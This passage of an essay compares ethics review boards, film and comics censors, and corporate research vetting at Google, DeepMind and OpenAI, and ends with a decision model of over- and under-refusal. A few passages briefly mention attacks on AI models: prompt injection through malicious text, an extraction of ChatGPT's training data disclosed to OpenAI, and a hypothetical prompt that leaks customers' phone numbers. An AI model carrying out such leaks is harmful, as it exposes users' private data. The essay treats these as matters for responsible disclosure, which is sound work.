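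Fear of lawsuits works differently, because it leads the board to protect the university as well. Ruth Malone and her colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted to find out how many shops in a poor neighbourhood illegally sold single cigarettes. Prosecutors had promised in writing not to charge anyone. Katz reports that the IRB consulted the university's lawyers and risk managers and then blocked the study, arguing that the researchers would give shop assistants an opportunity to break the law.

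Katz adds a motive for wider review that doesn't come from regulators or courts. Academics on these boards see unfinished proposals from fields with unfamiliar methods, and many look poor to them. The chair of one IRB said that if a project was badly designed, any risk was too great, even wasting a participant's time. A board that thinks this way is reviewing the quality of research as well as its ethics.

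### Schrag's case against reviewing social science

Governments imposed prior review on medicine after a documented series of abuses, and Schrag argues that social science has no comparable record, either before review or since. Stuart Plattner, who handled human subjects questions at the National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006, never learned of anyone harmed by anthropological research. Schrag admits exceptions. The sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh shared some of his notes with two powerful residents of a Chicago housing project, who used them to extort money from their neighbours. A decent confidentiality plan, of the sort IRBs ask for, might have prevented that.

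His next premise is that reviewers overestimate the dangers of the work because they don't understand it. Boards often assume that asking people about past trauma will traumatise them again, although research suggests that many benefit from talking about it. He also argues that medical ethics gives wrong answers outside medicine. A doctor should not harm a patient for the sake of knowledge, but a sociologist who exposes police brutality may harm some of the people studied, and ought to.

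Irena Grugulis wanted to watch how people at a computer games company learned their skills. Her ethics committee demanded written consent from all of the roughly 250 people in the offices, every delivery person, and any barista or waitress who served her while she chatted with an informant. That would have made the study impossible. After a long correspondence, the committee grudgingly dropped its mistaken demand, so she lost time but could still do the study.

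An ethics committee stopped the anthropologist Scott Atran from interviewing failed suicide bombers about why people turn to terrorism. It held that prisoners cannot freely consent, and that the interviews might put terrorists still at large at risk of arrest. The worry about consent is serious, since prisoners may feel they have little choice. But in its second objection, the committee treated the arrest of a would-be bomber as a harm from which research ethics should protect him. Schrag objects that a committee can reach that conclusion by faithfully applying medical principles.

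He concludes that the defenders of review carry the burden of proof, because review is coercive and has long obstructed research. His alternatives include ethics training within each discipline and, for some work, a check just before publication, when an outside reader can look for passages that might hurt an identifiable person instead of guessing what the fieldwork will turn up. A reader can reject parts of his argument and still conclude that most interviews with consenting adults should go ahead without a board's permission.

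### Schneider's case for abolishing IRBs

Carl Schneider, a professor of law and internal medicine at the University of Michigan, argues in his book *The Censor's Hand* that IRBs should be abolished for medical research too. He told Inside Higher Ed that most research, including medical research, carries risks no greater than those people handle every day without government supervision. He also cited reports that dealing with IRBs can take up 15 percent of a multisite study's budget, and said there is no good evidence that boards protect anyone.

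Schneider thinks IRBs should be abolished because their faults lie in their design, which better management can't repair. He says they have no clear limits on their jurisdiction, no firm rules and no duty to explain their decisions, and that no committee could be expert in everything it reviews. He would rely instead on punishing wrongdoers afterwards. Society already regulates doctors and journalists mainly this way, through sanctions and lawsuits, even though doctors give unproved treatments every day without asking a board first and journalists damage reputations in ways that researchers would find unethical.

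The comparison with journalists is persuasive for interviews, but the one with doctors is weaker. A doctor is supposed to choose the best treatment for the patient, while a researcher also wants data and may put collecting it before a sick person's treatment, as officials did at Tuskegee. Schneider also needs much more evidence than Schrag, since he has to show that review is useless even where the historical record is worst.

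### The defenders' replies

Defenders answer that the horror stories are a biased sample. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, a hostile review of Schneider's book, points out that nobody goes public when a board makes a sensible suggestion. This is a good reason not to count anecdotes. But Schrag also cites a survey in which 8 percent of ethnographers thought the changes their committees recommended would protect informants, and 32 percent thought they would harm the people studied. Annoyed researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the figures still make a silent majority of satisfied researchers seem unlikely.

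A second reply is that medical research has continued to harm people. Pacific Standard describes Dan Markingson, a 26-year-old with a psychotic illness whom researchers coerced into a study of antipsychotic drugs. They ignored concerns about his worsening condition, and in 2004 he killed himself. An IRB had reviewed the study, at least perfunctorily, so Schneider's supporters can cite it as proof that boards don't work. The magazine concludes instead that such a study needs more and better review. That seems the stronger reading, because a lawsuit could not have helped Markingson after his death. But his case has no bearing on whether questions about school busing should need a board's approval.

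The hardest defense of review to test is that it deters abuse. A researcher who knows that a board will read the proposal may never write an abusive one, which leaves no record of what the board prevented. Charles McCarthy, the head of OPRR, made this argument in 1980 to keep interviews under review, claiming that documented abuses were rare because the policy was working. Schrag compares this to crediting a magic rock with keeping tigers out of an American town.

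Research that escaped review offers some evidence against deterrence as the explanation for social science's fairly clean record. In 1979 federal officials found that most of their department's own surveys had gone ahead without IRB review, and they saw no evidence of bad consequences. Those who later tightened the looser rules of the 1980s didn't cite a flood of unethical social research under them either. This evidence is weak because nobody was systematically looking for harm in either case. Deterrence is much more believable in medicine, where serious abuses occurred before review was introduced.

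### Attempts to narrow the remit

The revised Common Rule, which governs studies begun since January 2019, excluded oral history, journalism, biography and similar work about particular individuals from its definition of research. It also widened the exemptions for surveys and interviews. For example, when researchers record sensitive answers under people's names, the study can still be exempt if the board checks the privacy and confidentiality arrangements.

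Schrag maintained in IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017) that the changes fell short and that oversight of social science remained arbitrary and inconsistent. Universities could also still require researchers to ask the board to confirm an exemption. In 2006, a committee of the American Association of University Professors had called for interviews and surveys with autonomous adults to be exempt without any board's approval.

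A second change removed the box from the federal agreement. The government had announced the removal in the preamble to the revised rule, as Kelly (2024) explains in *The Implications of "checking the box" on Your Federalwide Assurance*. It finally removed the box in March 2026, on the schedule set out in the *February/March Newsletter* (2026) of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), OPRR's successor. A university may still apply the Common Rule to all its research as internal policy, according to OHRP's supporting statement for the *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, but OHRP will no longer oversee the research that falls outside the federal rules.

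The 2026 change removes one of the White Paper's five causes and weakens another, because a mistake in an unfunded interview study no longer gets a university in trouble with OHRP. The university's lawyers may still worry about lawsuits, and its staff may see no reason to drop a procedure everyone is used to.

It is also a crude way to narrow the remit, because a study's funding source is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A privately funded trial of a new surgical technique may lose federal oversight unless another law covers it, while a harmless federally funded study keeps that oversight if it doesn't qualify for an exemption. One commenter on the proposal warned that in some states, such as Virginia, the change would also affect which studies are protected by state law.

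### What counts as safety at OpenAI

Like IRBs, OpenAI's SSC has an unclear remit, because the company has not published a definition of "safety and security". Kolter, its chair, told O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to human existence. His examples included the security of the model weights and an agent that accidentally leaks data after reading malicious text.

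Kolter's inclusion of mental health could pass the test for a justified extension. A few months earlier, a California teenager had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents had sued OpenAI. The alleged harm was grave, and reviewers can ask for tests of how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. But outsiders can't tell whether mental health was always part of the remit or, if it was added later, who added it and on what evidence. The same phrase could come to cover a chatbot's political opinions or humor without anyone deciding that it should.

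IRBs expanded their control over people with little power to resist, such as graduate students who needed approval to finish their degrees. The SSC's four members, by contrast, face managers who have strong reason to argue for a narrow reading of "safety" when a flagship model is at stake, but much less reason to fight over another disclaimer or page of documentation. The committee could therefore end up reviewing more minor matters while losing authority over major decisions.

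OpenAI could make both changes visible by publishing a definition and logging each addition to it with the date and the harm that prompted it. Somebody would also have to keep reading it. Pool had died by the time federal officials rewrote the interview exemption, and no other social scientist had taken over watching them.

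## What happens when reviewers judge content

A review body has a remit, which determines what it reviews, and a standard, which determines what it may refuse. Some standards leave little room for the reviewer's taste. For example, British law has since 1937 forbidden cinemas to show scenes that film-makers staged by cruelly hurting an animal. A film's director and its harshest critic can both find out how the crew made a horse fall, and they should get the same answer. If the law banned "immoral" films instead, each would rely on their own opinion of the film.

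AI reviewers can work under either kind of standard. Suppose they may block a model that makes novices more than twice as likely to succeed at growing a virus. They need a trial that shows this increase, and a sceptical product manager can have somebody else repeat the trial. If they may block a model for being "irresponsible", the product manager can argue with the decision but has no evidence to check.

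### Film boards and their standards

US states began licensing films in 1911, according to the Free Speech Center's *Kingsley International Pictures v. Board of Regents*. Ohio's 1913 law let the state's board approve only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". The Mutual Film Corporation, a distributor, objected that these words set no standard, so board members would follow their own views and reject one propaganda film while passing another.

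The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). It considered film a business, not part of the press, and it answered the complaint about vagueness by saying that general terms get their precision "from the sense and experience of men". The lower court had also said that a narrower law would be easier to evade. AI reviewers face the same difficulty, since next year's model may do harm that nobody thought to list. But experience makes a general word precise only where people's experience agrees, as it may for "poisonous" but doesn't for "moral".

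The ruling allowed decades of film censorship, according to EBSCO's *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (2023). Some censors used their power over morals to settle political questions. Kansas had a law similar to Ohio's against sacrilegious, obscene or indecent films, and in 1937 its board ordered a newsreel company to cut a senator's attack on President Roosevelt's plan to add judges to the Supreme Court. Ten years later, Memphis's city censors banned *Curley*, a children's comedy, because it showed Black and white children at school together.

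New York's list of grounds was longer. The state could refuse a film that was "obscene, indecent, immoral, inhuman, sacrilegious", or that would tend to corrupt morals or incite to crime. Its film division twice licensed *The Miracle*, an Italian film in which a simple-minded goatherd mistakes a stranger for St Joseph and believes that God has given her the child she bears. After it opened in December 1950, the Legion of Decency, a private Catholic organisation, denounced it, and New York's cardinal condemned it. The Regents, who ran the state's education department, received hundreds of letters for and against the film. Three Regents watched it and found it sacrilegious, and in February 1951 the Regents cancelled its licences.

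Neither the law nor the film had changed since the division approved it. Catholics themselves disagreed about the film. The Vatican's film office had called it an abominable profanation, but the critic for the Vatican's newspaper criticized it on several points without calling it sacrilegious. In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects films and that a state may not ban one as sacrilegious. Justice Clark wrote that a censor applying that word would have no charts except "those provided by the most vocal and powerful orthodoxies". New York's vague standard exposed its reviewers to pressure from whoever complained loudest instead of giving them more freedom.

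Two years later the Court also overturned Ohio's ban on *M* and New York's ban on *La Ronde*, offering little explanation beyond a citation of the *Miracle* case. *The Censorship Ruling* (1954), in the trade paper Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin, called the ruling's words drab and colourless. New York's legislature then tried to repair the law by defining "immoral" to include any film that presented acts of sexual immorality as "desirable, acceptable or proper patterns of behavior".

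An outsider could apply most of that standard. The film division used it to refuse a licence for a film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* unless the distributor cut three scenes. When the distributor appealed, the Regents decided that the whole theme was immoral because the film presented adultery as proper. The state's highest court upheld the ban, although its judges agreed that the film was not obscene. In *Kingsley International Pictures Corp. v. Regents* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the ban because New York had suppressed the film for advocating an idea.

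The new definition reduced the guesswork, but what the board targeted was no more dangerous than before. A content standard therefore has to specify a harm as well as be clear. A rule such as "No paper may mention a fault in our products" is clear but specifies no harm.

The justices disagreed about how to fix this. Three of them thought the statute valid and only the decision on this film wrong, Berry writes in *Constitutional Law*. Their approach would have required judges to watch films one by one. Justice Black refused to do that and had not seen *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. He wrote that each justice would end up applying his own idea of immorality, and film-makers could not know in advance how the justices would rule. He observed that New York's court objected to the film for making adultery too alluring, while D. H. Lawrence, who wrote the novel, would have censored work that made sex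 ugly.

The Court did not rule in any of these cases that states could never license films, and the boards survived until it examined their procedures in the 1960s.

### Censors with no power to ban

Hollywood's censors worked for the studios' trade association, which adopted its Production Code in 1930. From 1934, under threat of Catholic boycotts, an office led by Joseph Breen enforced the code. A studio that released a film without the office's seal risked a $25,000 fine from the association. Losing the audience was a bigger threat, because the major studios owned many of the best cinemas and had agreed not to show unsealed films there. Breen's staff read scripts before shooting, so much of what they stopped was never filmed.

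The Code's stated purpose was to protect the audience's moral standards. Until 1956 it also banned films from showing sexual relationships between Black and white people, which protected segregation. Its influence weakened after a 1948 antitrust ruling led the studios to give up their cinemas. In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal, though its characters talk lightly about seduction, and made money on the comedy.

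American comics publishers copied the arrangement in 1954, after a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comics caused delinquency. Distributors and newsagents wanted to see the seal of the Comics Code Authority, so a publisher who couldn't get it had trouble getting its comics into shops. The code banned vampires and ghouls. It also banned showing policemen, judges or officials in a way that might create disrespect for authority, though no one had shown that such portrayals made children delinquent.

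Two of the Authority's refusals are hard to connect with delinquency. William Gaines, the publisher of EC Comics, wanted to reprint a story in which an astronaut judges a planet of robots unfit to join the galaxy because the orange ones discriminate against the blue ones. In the last panel, the astronaut takes off his helmet, revealing that he is Black. By Gaines's account, the Authority's administrator told him to change the astronaut's race. Gaines refused, printed the story as it was in 1956, and soon gave up comic books for *Mad* magazine. In 1971 the federal health department asked Marvel for a story warning young readers about drugs. The Authority would not approve the resulting issues of *Spider-Man* because its code did not allow drugs in comics. Marvel published them without the seal, and the Authority relaxed the rule that year. The Authority lasted until 2011, when its last members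 left.

Rhode Island's commission had even less formal power. The state legislature created the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth in 1956, with nine unpaid members, to educate the public about obscene books and recommend prosecutions. It could not ban, seize or fine, but it sent notices to distributors. Max Silverstein & Sons, which distributed four New York publishers' paperbacks in most of the state, had received at least 35 by the time the publishers sued. In a typical notice, the commission listed books and magazines it found objectionable for readers under 18, thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution. It also sent the notice to the local police.

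A policeman usually visited soon afterwards to ask what Silverstein had done. By then Silverstein had generally stopped filling orders, sent his staff to collect unsold copies from shops, and returned them to the publishers. By January 1960 the commission had listed more than a hundred publications, including the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*, issues of *Playboy* and some horror comics. Adults as well as teenagers lost access to them. The state's own attorney general conceded that several of the publications were not legally obscene. In one notice, the commission told Silverstein to use the list as a guide to similar publications that it did not name, so he had to guess what else it would object to.

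The state argued that the commission only gave advice. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) and found the scheme unconstitutional by eight votes to one, according to the Free Speech Center. Justice Brennan explained that the distributor had not gone to court himself because losing a few titles costs a distributor too little to justify a lawsuit, whereas the publisher had invested in the book. As in this case, a censor's letters often go to someone other than the person best able to resist.

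An adviser inside a company can gain the same sort of power. A safety group with no right to block anything may still stop a launch if managers expect its objections to reach a regulator. That is useful when the danger is real. But when the group works through hints and worried emails, there is no decision for anyone to challenge.

### Britain's Lord Chamberlain

Unlike Rhode Island's commission, the Lord Chamberlain had formal power to censor. Robert Walpole's government gave him statutory control over plays in 1737, after London theatres had mocked the government. An act of 1843 narrowed his grounds for banning a play to protecting "good manners, decorum or the public peace", but he did not have to give reasons, and authors could not appeal.

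In practice, those words protected Adolf Hitler from offence. In 1938 Terence Rattigan and a friend wrote *Follow My Leader*, a farce about a dictatorship much like Germany. The Lord Chamberlain refused to license it while the government was still trying to stay on good terms with Berlin, and theatres could stage it only after the war had begun.

Theatres learned to avoid the Lord Chamberlain by turning themselves into private clubs. The Royal Court did this in 1965 for Edward Bond's *Saved*, in which a gang of young men stone a baby to death in its pram. The Lord Chamberlain had demanded cuts that Bond would not make. The theatre was prosecuted and convicted, but the case hurt the licensing system's reputation more than the play's. In 1967 a parliamentary committee recommended ending licensing, and Parliament did so the next year. Since then British law has dealt with obscene plays by prosecution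 after they are performed. The attorney general must consent to the prosecution, and the theatre may argue that the play served the public good.

### The case for the codes

These bodies had good reasons to exist. In the early 1920s, film-makers faced censorship bills in dozens of states, each of which might have demanded different cuts. No state created a lasting censorship board after Virginia did in 1922. The industry's promise to clean itself up probably helped prevent more boards, although the studios also lobbied hard against the bills and their Code came eight years later. The Senate subcommittee on delinquency rejected government censorship of comics and preferred that publishers police themselves.

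A licence could also protect its holder. Many British theatre managers wanted the Lord Chamberlain to keep licensing plays, because a play he had approved was unlikely to land them in court. AI companies may come to value outside approval for the same reason.

But avoiding state control sometimes left publishers worse off. Courts could restrain a government censor, and in 1948 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law against magazines full of bloodshed and crime because it was too vague. The comics publishers then adopted a code that was probably stricter than anything the state could have enforced, and the First Amendment did not protect Gaines from his own trade association.

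Ratings lasted better than bans. Hollywood replaced its Production Code with age ratings in 1968 and still uses them. In 1984 the British Board of Film Censors renamed itself the British Board of Film Classification. The American video game industry introduced ratings in 1994 under pressure from the Senate. A rating describes what a film contains and lets adults decide whether to watch it, so a mistaken rating does limited damage. Ratings still lead to some censorship, because many cinemas won't show a film with the most restrictive rating and producers cut scenes to avoid it.

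AI companies could borrow this approach for what a chatbot may write about sex or violence, where the reader is the main person at risk. It wouldn't work for a model that helps someone attack a hospital, because an accurate label doesn't protect patients who have never used the software.

### Google's "sensitive topics"

Companies also review what their researchers write. In June 2020, Google began requiring a new round of checks for papers on certain subjects, according to employees who spoke to Reuters. The Reuters story *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (Insurance Journal, 2020) reports that these included face analysis, race, the oil industry, Israel, insurance, home security, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting. Google already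 had a separate review for trade secrets and similar problems.

Topics on the list, such as insurance, were easy to identify, but the list only determined which papers got the extra readers. An internal web page mentioned "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues" as things those readers should look for. That phrase gave lawyers and press officers about as much discretion as Ohio gave its film board, and it didn't separate harm to the public from harm to Google.

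A senior manager told the researchers behind one paper, on recommendation systems like YouTube's, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version said that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and its authors had removed every reference to Google products. In another case, a source told Reuters, reviewers had the authors soften a remark about mistakes by Google Translate. Both changes left readers knowing less about the faults of products they used, and neither kept a dangerous method from anyone.

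This review became famous through a dispute over a paper, though Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics process. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, and her co-authors had argued in it that language models could disadvantage marginalised people. Gebru said Google fired her in December 2020 after she questioned an order not to publish the paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, the senior vice-president responsible for research, said the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them.

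Any academic referee might raise Dean's objection, and it may have been fair. But a referee works for a journal with no stake in the models being criticized, and an author can submit a rejected paper to another journal. Gebru's critics were her employers, and they made the final decision on whether she could publish under Google's name. The paper came out at an academic conference the following March, after she had left, and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Even if the paper was flawed, keeping it inside the company would not have prevented any injury.

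Google could point out that its researchers published a lot of unwelcome material. Dean counted more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, out of over 1,000 projects. Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked researchers to avoid negative portrayals, too few to estimate how common such requests were. Four staff researchers nevertheless told Reuters that the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, called it the beginning of "a serious problem of censorship".

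### DeepMind's embargoes and OpenAI's economists

Google DeepMind later tightened its own rules, mainly for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter vetting, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and papers the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* and *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers could not be published at all. One researcher doubted that the company would now publish the Transformer paper, in which Google researchers introduced the design behind today's language models in 2017.

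A company is entitled to keep trade secrets, and a fixed six-month wait is at least predictable. People worried about AI might even welcome the policy, since it slows the spread of methods for building more powerful models. But according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing worse than others. Outsiders need those results to judge whether a model is safe, and "strategic" is broad enough to cover them.

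Tom Cunningham, a researcher on OpenAI's economics team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Wired, which broke the story, cited four sources who said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's negative effects, such as lost jobs. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope (CleanTechnica, 2025).

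Both accounts could be accurate, since a team can take on more subjects and still find some results harder to publish. The reporting line gives some reason for suspicion, because it puts the people who measure job losses under a department with an interest in favourable headlines. OpenAI's chief economist, who manages the team, reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose career has been in political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

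The team's published work cannot settle the matter. The team has reported that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. In November 2026 it reported a pilot in which scientists estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*. Each paper could be sound and the collection still misleading if a team studied ten questions and published only the four with favorable answers. To check for that, an outsider would need a list of all the papers researchers submitted for approval, including those never published.

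Slow, tedious review can stop people from publishing even if reviewers never reject their work. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 to continue his work elsewhere, partly because the company's limits on publishing had "become too much". He complained that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about.

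The word "sensitive" was central to another dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI parted with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*). "Sensitive" can describe a password, a recipe for misusing a model or a poor test result. If a rule uses one word for all three, a company can punish someone for revealing a poor test result as if they had revealed a password.

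### A paper that is both hazardous and embarrassing

A reviewer checking for hazard asks whether someone could use a publication to hurt people, while one checking for reputation asks whether readers will think less of the company. Either concern can lead a reviewer to request cuts or a delay, and a company can describe both as safety. To tell them apart, it helps to check whether a cut removes something an attacker could use or something a reader could hold against the company.

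A 2020 Google paper raised both problems. Its researchers had found that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. An attacker might exploit that, and a company that trains such models would rather not publicize it. A draft described how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After a review that took more than 100 emails, the researchers removed the discussion of those legal risks, and Google published the paper.

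Removing the paragraph on privacy law protected Google from having its own scientists quoted in a lawsuit. A company's lawyers can reasonably want that, but it has nothing to do with public safety, since an attacker would learn nothing from the paragraph. The reviewers may also have discussed the hazard in those emails, but the known change addressed the embarrassment to Google.

Three years later, a team led by DeepMind researchers handled a similar finding much better. The team had extracted several megabytes of ChatGPT's training data for about $200. According to SC Media's *What can you get for $200?*, they told OpenAI on 30 August 2023, OpenAI issued a patch, and they published on 28 November, 90 days after the warning. The limited delay gave OpenAI time to act, and readers still got the finding. The case was easy in one respect, because the embarrassment fell on a competitor. A leak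 in Gemini, Google's own model, would have been a better test of DeepMind's reviewers.

Suppose researchers write up a prompt that makes Gemini reveal customers' phone numbers. A safety reviewer would withhold the prompt until engineers fixed the fault, then allow everything to be published. A press officer would release the prompt once it no longer worked, but would want to cut the sentence on how many customers the fault had exposed. If one committee does both jobs, it can make both cuts and call them safety decisions. The company could instead limit its safety reviewers to passages that might help an attacker, require them to write down the harm they fear, and leave the press officer to argue for other changes in the company's name. The press officer might still get the sentence cut, but nobody would mistake that for a safety decision.

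This no longer holds if engineers can't fix the fault. Attackers would then learn where to look from even a bare statement that Gemini leaks phone numbers, so the safety reviewer and the press officer would both want to say nothing publicly while the fault lasted. But the safety reviewer would want to privately warn the affected customers, a regulator and other developers whose models might have the same fault. The press officer would be more reluctant the more people were told.

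## Why reviewers refuse too much or too little

Reviewers who know what they may refuse, and on what grounds, still have to decide how much risk to accept. Two reviewers with the same test results can reach opposite decisions because one would be hurt by a mistaken approval and the other by a mistaken refusal. A small model of the decision shows how much they can differ.

### The release threshold

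Suppose that releasing an AI model brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it is harmful, and that *p* is the probability that it is harmful. Blocking the release brings zero. On average, releasing it is then worth

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

This is positive, and releasing is right, when *p* is below the release threshold, *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*). With *B* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. A reviewer should release a model with a 5% chance of causing harm, because releasing it gains 5 on average, and block one with a 30% chance, because releasing it would lose 20 on average.

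An official who takes the blame for any disaster but rarely hears about lost benefits may refuse too much. If she counts all of the loss but only a tenth of the benefit, she acts as though *B* were 1 instead of 10. Her threshold for blocking drops to 1 ÷ 91, or about 1.1%, so she blocks the model with the 5% chance of harm. A launch manager may refuse too little if his bonus depends on the release and strangers bear most of the harm. If he counts all of the benefit but only a tenth of the loss, he acts as though *L* were 9 instead of 90. His threshold rises to 10 ÷ 19, or about 53%, so he releases the model with the 30% chance of harm.

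The official and the manager can make these mistakes without being stupid or dishonest, even if they agree about every test. Replacing them with wiser people who face the same rewards and penalties might not change much. In this example, the official's worst refusal gives up a release worth almost 9, while the manager's worst approval loses about 43.

The model leaves out that real reviewers constantly ask for more tests. Suppose a test would show for certain whether an AI model is harmful, and waiting for it reduces the payoff by 1. If the chance of harm is 5%, testing first is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, compared with 5 for releasing at once. So it may be to the SSC's credit that most of the delays Kolter described came from requests for data. But a delay spent rewording a disclaimer also reduces the payoff by 1, and the reviewers learn nothing about *p* from it.

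### Benefits that nobody misses

IRB members have good reason to behave like the official. If a study they approved kills somebody, there will be a grieving family and probably an investigation. If they delay a study that would have found a better treatment, the patients who die in the meantime never learn that the treatment was coming.

In the mid-1980s, a trial called ISIS-2 tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, on 17,200 people with suspected heart attacks in 16 countries. Together the drugs cut deaths from heart and circulatory causes over the next five weeks by 42%. British doctors could get consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form during a suspected heart attack. Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400.

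The physician Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider, the law professor who wants to abolish IRBs, estimated that about 6,500 Americans died because of the resulting delay. As Hunter explains in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (2015), they multiplied 19,633 eligible patients a month by eight months of delay, a 5.6-percentage-point fall in the death rate and a 75-percentage-point rise in the treatment's use. They used eight months because the trial would have finished that much sooner if American hospitals had enrolled as many patients a month as British ones did.

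Every number in that chain is disputable. The form may not explain all of the slow American recruitment. ISIS-2 may not have caused the whole rise in use, because an Italian trial published slightly earlier had already shown some benefit from streptokinase, according to *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*.

Hunter, who defends ethics review, argues that researchers owe patients informed consent whether or not a committee insists on it, so regulation is not to blame for the time it takes. He is right about consent, but his argument doesn't justify the length of the form. A review of Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill* on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which patients who read a short consent form scored twice as high on a comprehension test as those who read a long one. If the same is true of people having heart attacks, the American form took up time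 and left them understanding less than a shorter one would have.

Hunter also points out that delaying a trial causes no deaths if the treatment turns out not to work. ISIS-2 was an unusually successful trial of a treatment for a very common condition, so nobody can estimate the total harm from ethics review by multiplying its figure by the number of trials. In the model, *B* has to be the average benefit of everything a board delays, including the failures.

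Hunter's last objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research barely falls. But applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. If every trial starts that late, each good treatment reaches patients 77 days later, even if researchers finish as many trials a year as before. Hunter accepts that some lives may be lost this way, and that the evidence for the benefits of review is weak. He wants to get rid of delays that don't improve decisions, such as those caused by several committees reviewing the same study.

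In a second case, OHRP, the federal office that oversees IRBs, halted a study of a hospital checklist in 2007. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins had asked intensive care nurses to remind doctors to follow simple precautions, such as washing their hands, and had extended the scheme to hospitals across Michigan. The Johns Hopkins IRB had exempted the study from some requirements because it used no personal patient data. Astral Codex Ten reports that OHRP demanded consent from every patient, doctor and nurse, and approval from each hospital's own board. Most of the patients were unconscious, and some of the hospitals had no board. Officials defended the halt by suggesting that the checklist might keep doctors from more important work, or that the reminders might make doctors angry with the nurses.

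OHRP relented after about six months. Astral Codex Ten credits the checklist with saving about 1,500 lives during the study, but nobody knows how many patients died because of the halt. Officials probably backed down because the benefit was unusually easy to see. Unlike a study that a board stops before it starts, this one already had impressive results, and the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande was publicising them.

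In 2002, OHRP had also stopped a trial of fluids for ventilator patients because two doctors objected to the design of the researchers' previous trial. The new trial had enrolled 400 of a planned 1,000 patients. An expert panel unanimously praised the research, but the trial didn't resume until after a second panel, about a year after the halt. Astral Codex Ten attributes thousands of deaths to the delay but offers no calculation, so the number deserves little weight.

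### Seeing more of a problem as it becomes rarer

Even reviewers who care equally about both mistakes may become stricter without noticing as problems become rarer. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on how people's idea of a problem changes as it becomes less common. In the simplest, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. After the first 200, the researchers reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% for some students, who began to call dots blue that they would have rejected earlier. Students who kept seeing the same mix did not change.

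As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the in-between dots blue, even when they were told that blue dots would become rarer, or were asked to be consistent and promised $10 if they were among the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue. In another experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, the students began to count more neutral ones as threats.

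In the last experiment, 84 students played members of an IRB and approved or rejected 240 proposals of about 25 words each. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical based on other people's ratings. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction when it causes itching instead. A third of the first 96 proposals were unethical. For half the students, that share then fell in steps to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start, while the others were as strict as before.

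One explanation, which Albrecht and Spektor describe in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), is that people judge each case partly by how it ranks among those they have seen recently. Once the appalling proposals stop arriving, mediocre ones rank worst, so a board that succeeds in deterring dangerous studies could start treating mediocre ones as dangerous. According to Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert said that people whose job is to reduce a problem can't always tell when their work is done. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later study by Levari in which adding more extreme examples of the rare kind reduced or removed the effect. A committee could try keeping a few notorious old proposals at hand for comparison, though someone would have to test whether that works on real reviewers.

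Unlike these students, real reviewers have written rules, argue with one another, and make decisions that have consequences. Levari and colleagues tested the warnings and payments only with coloured dots.

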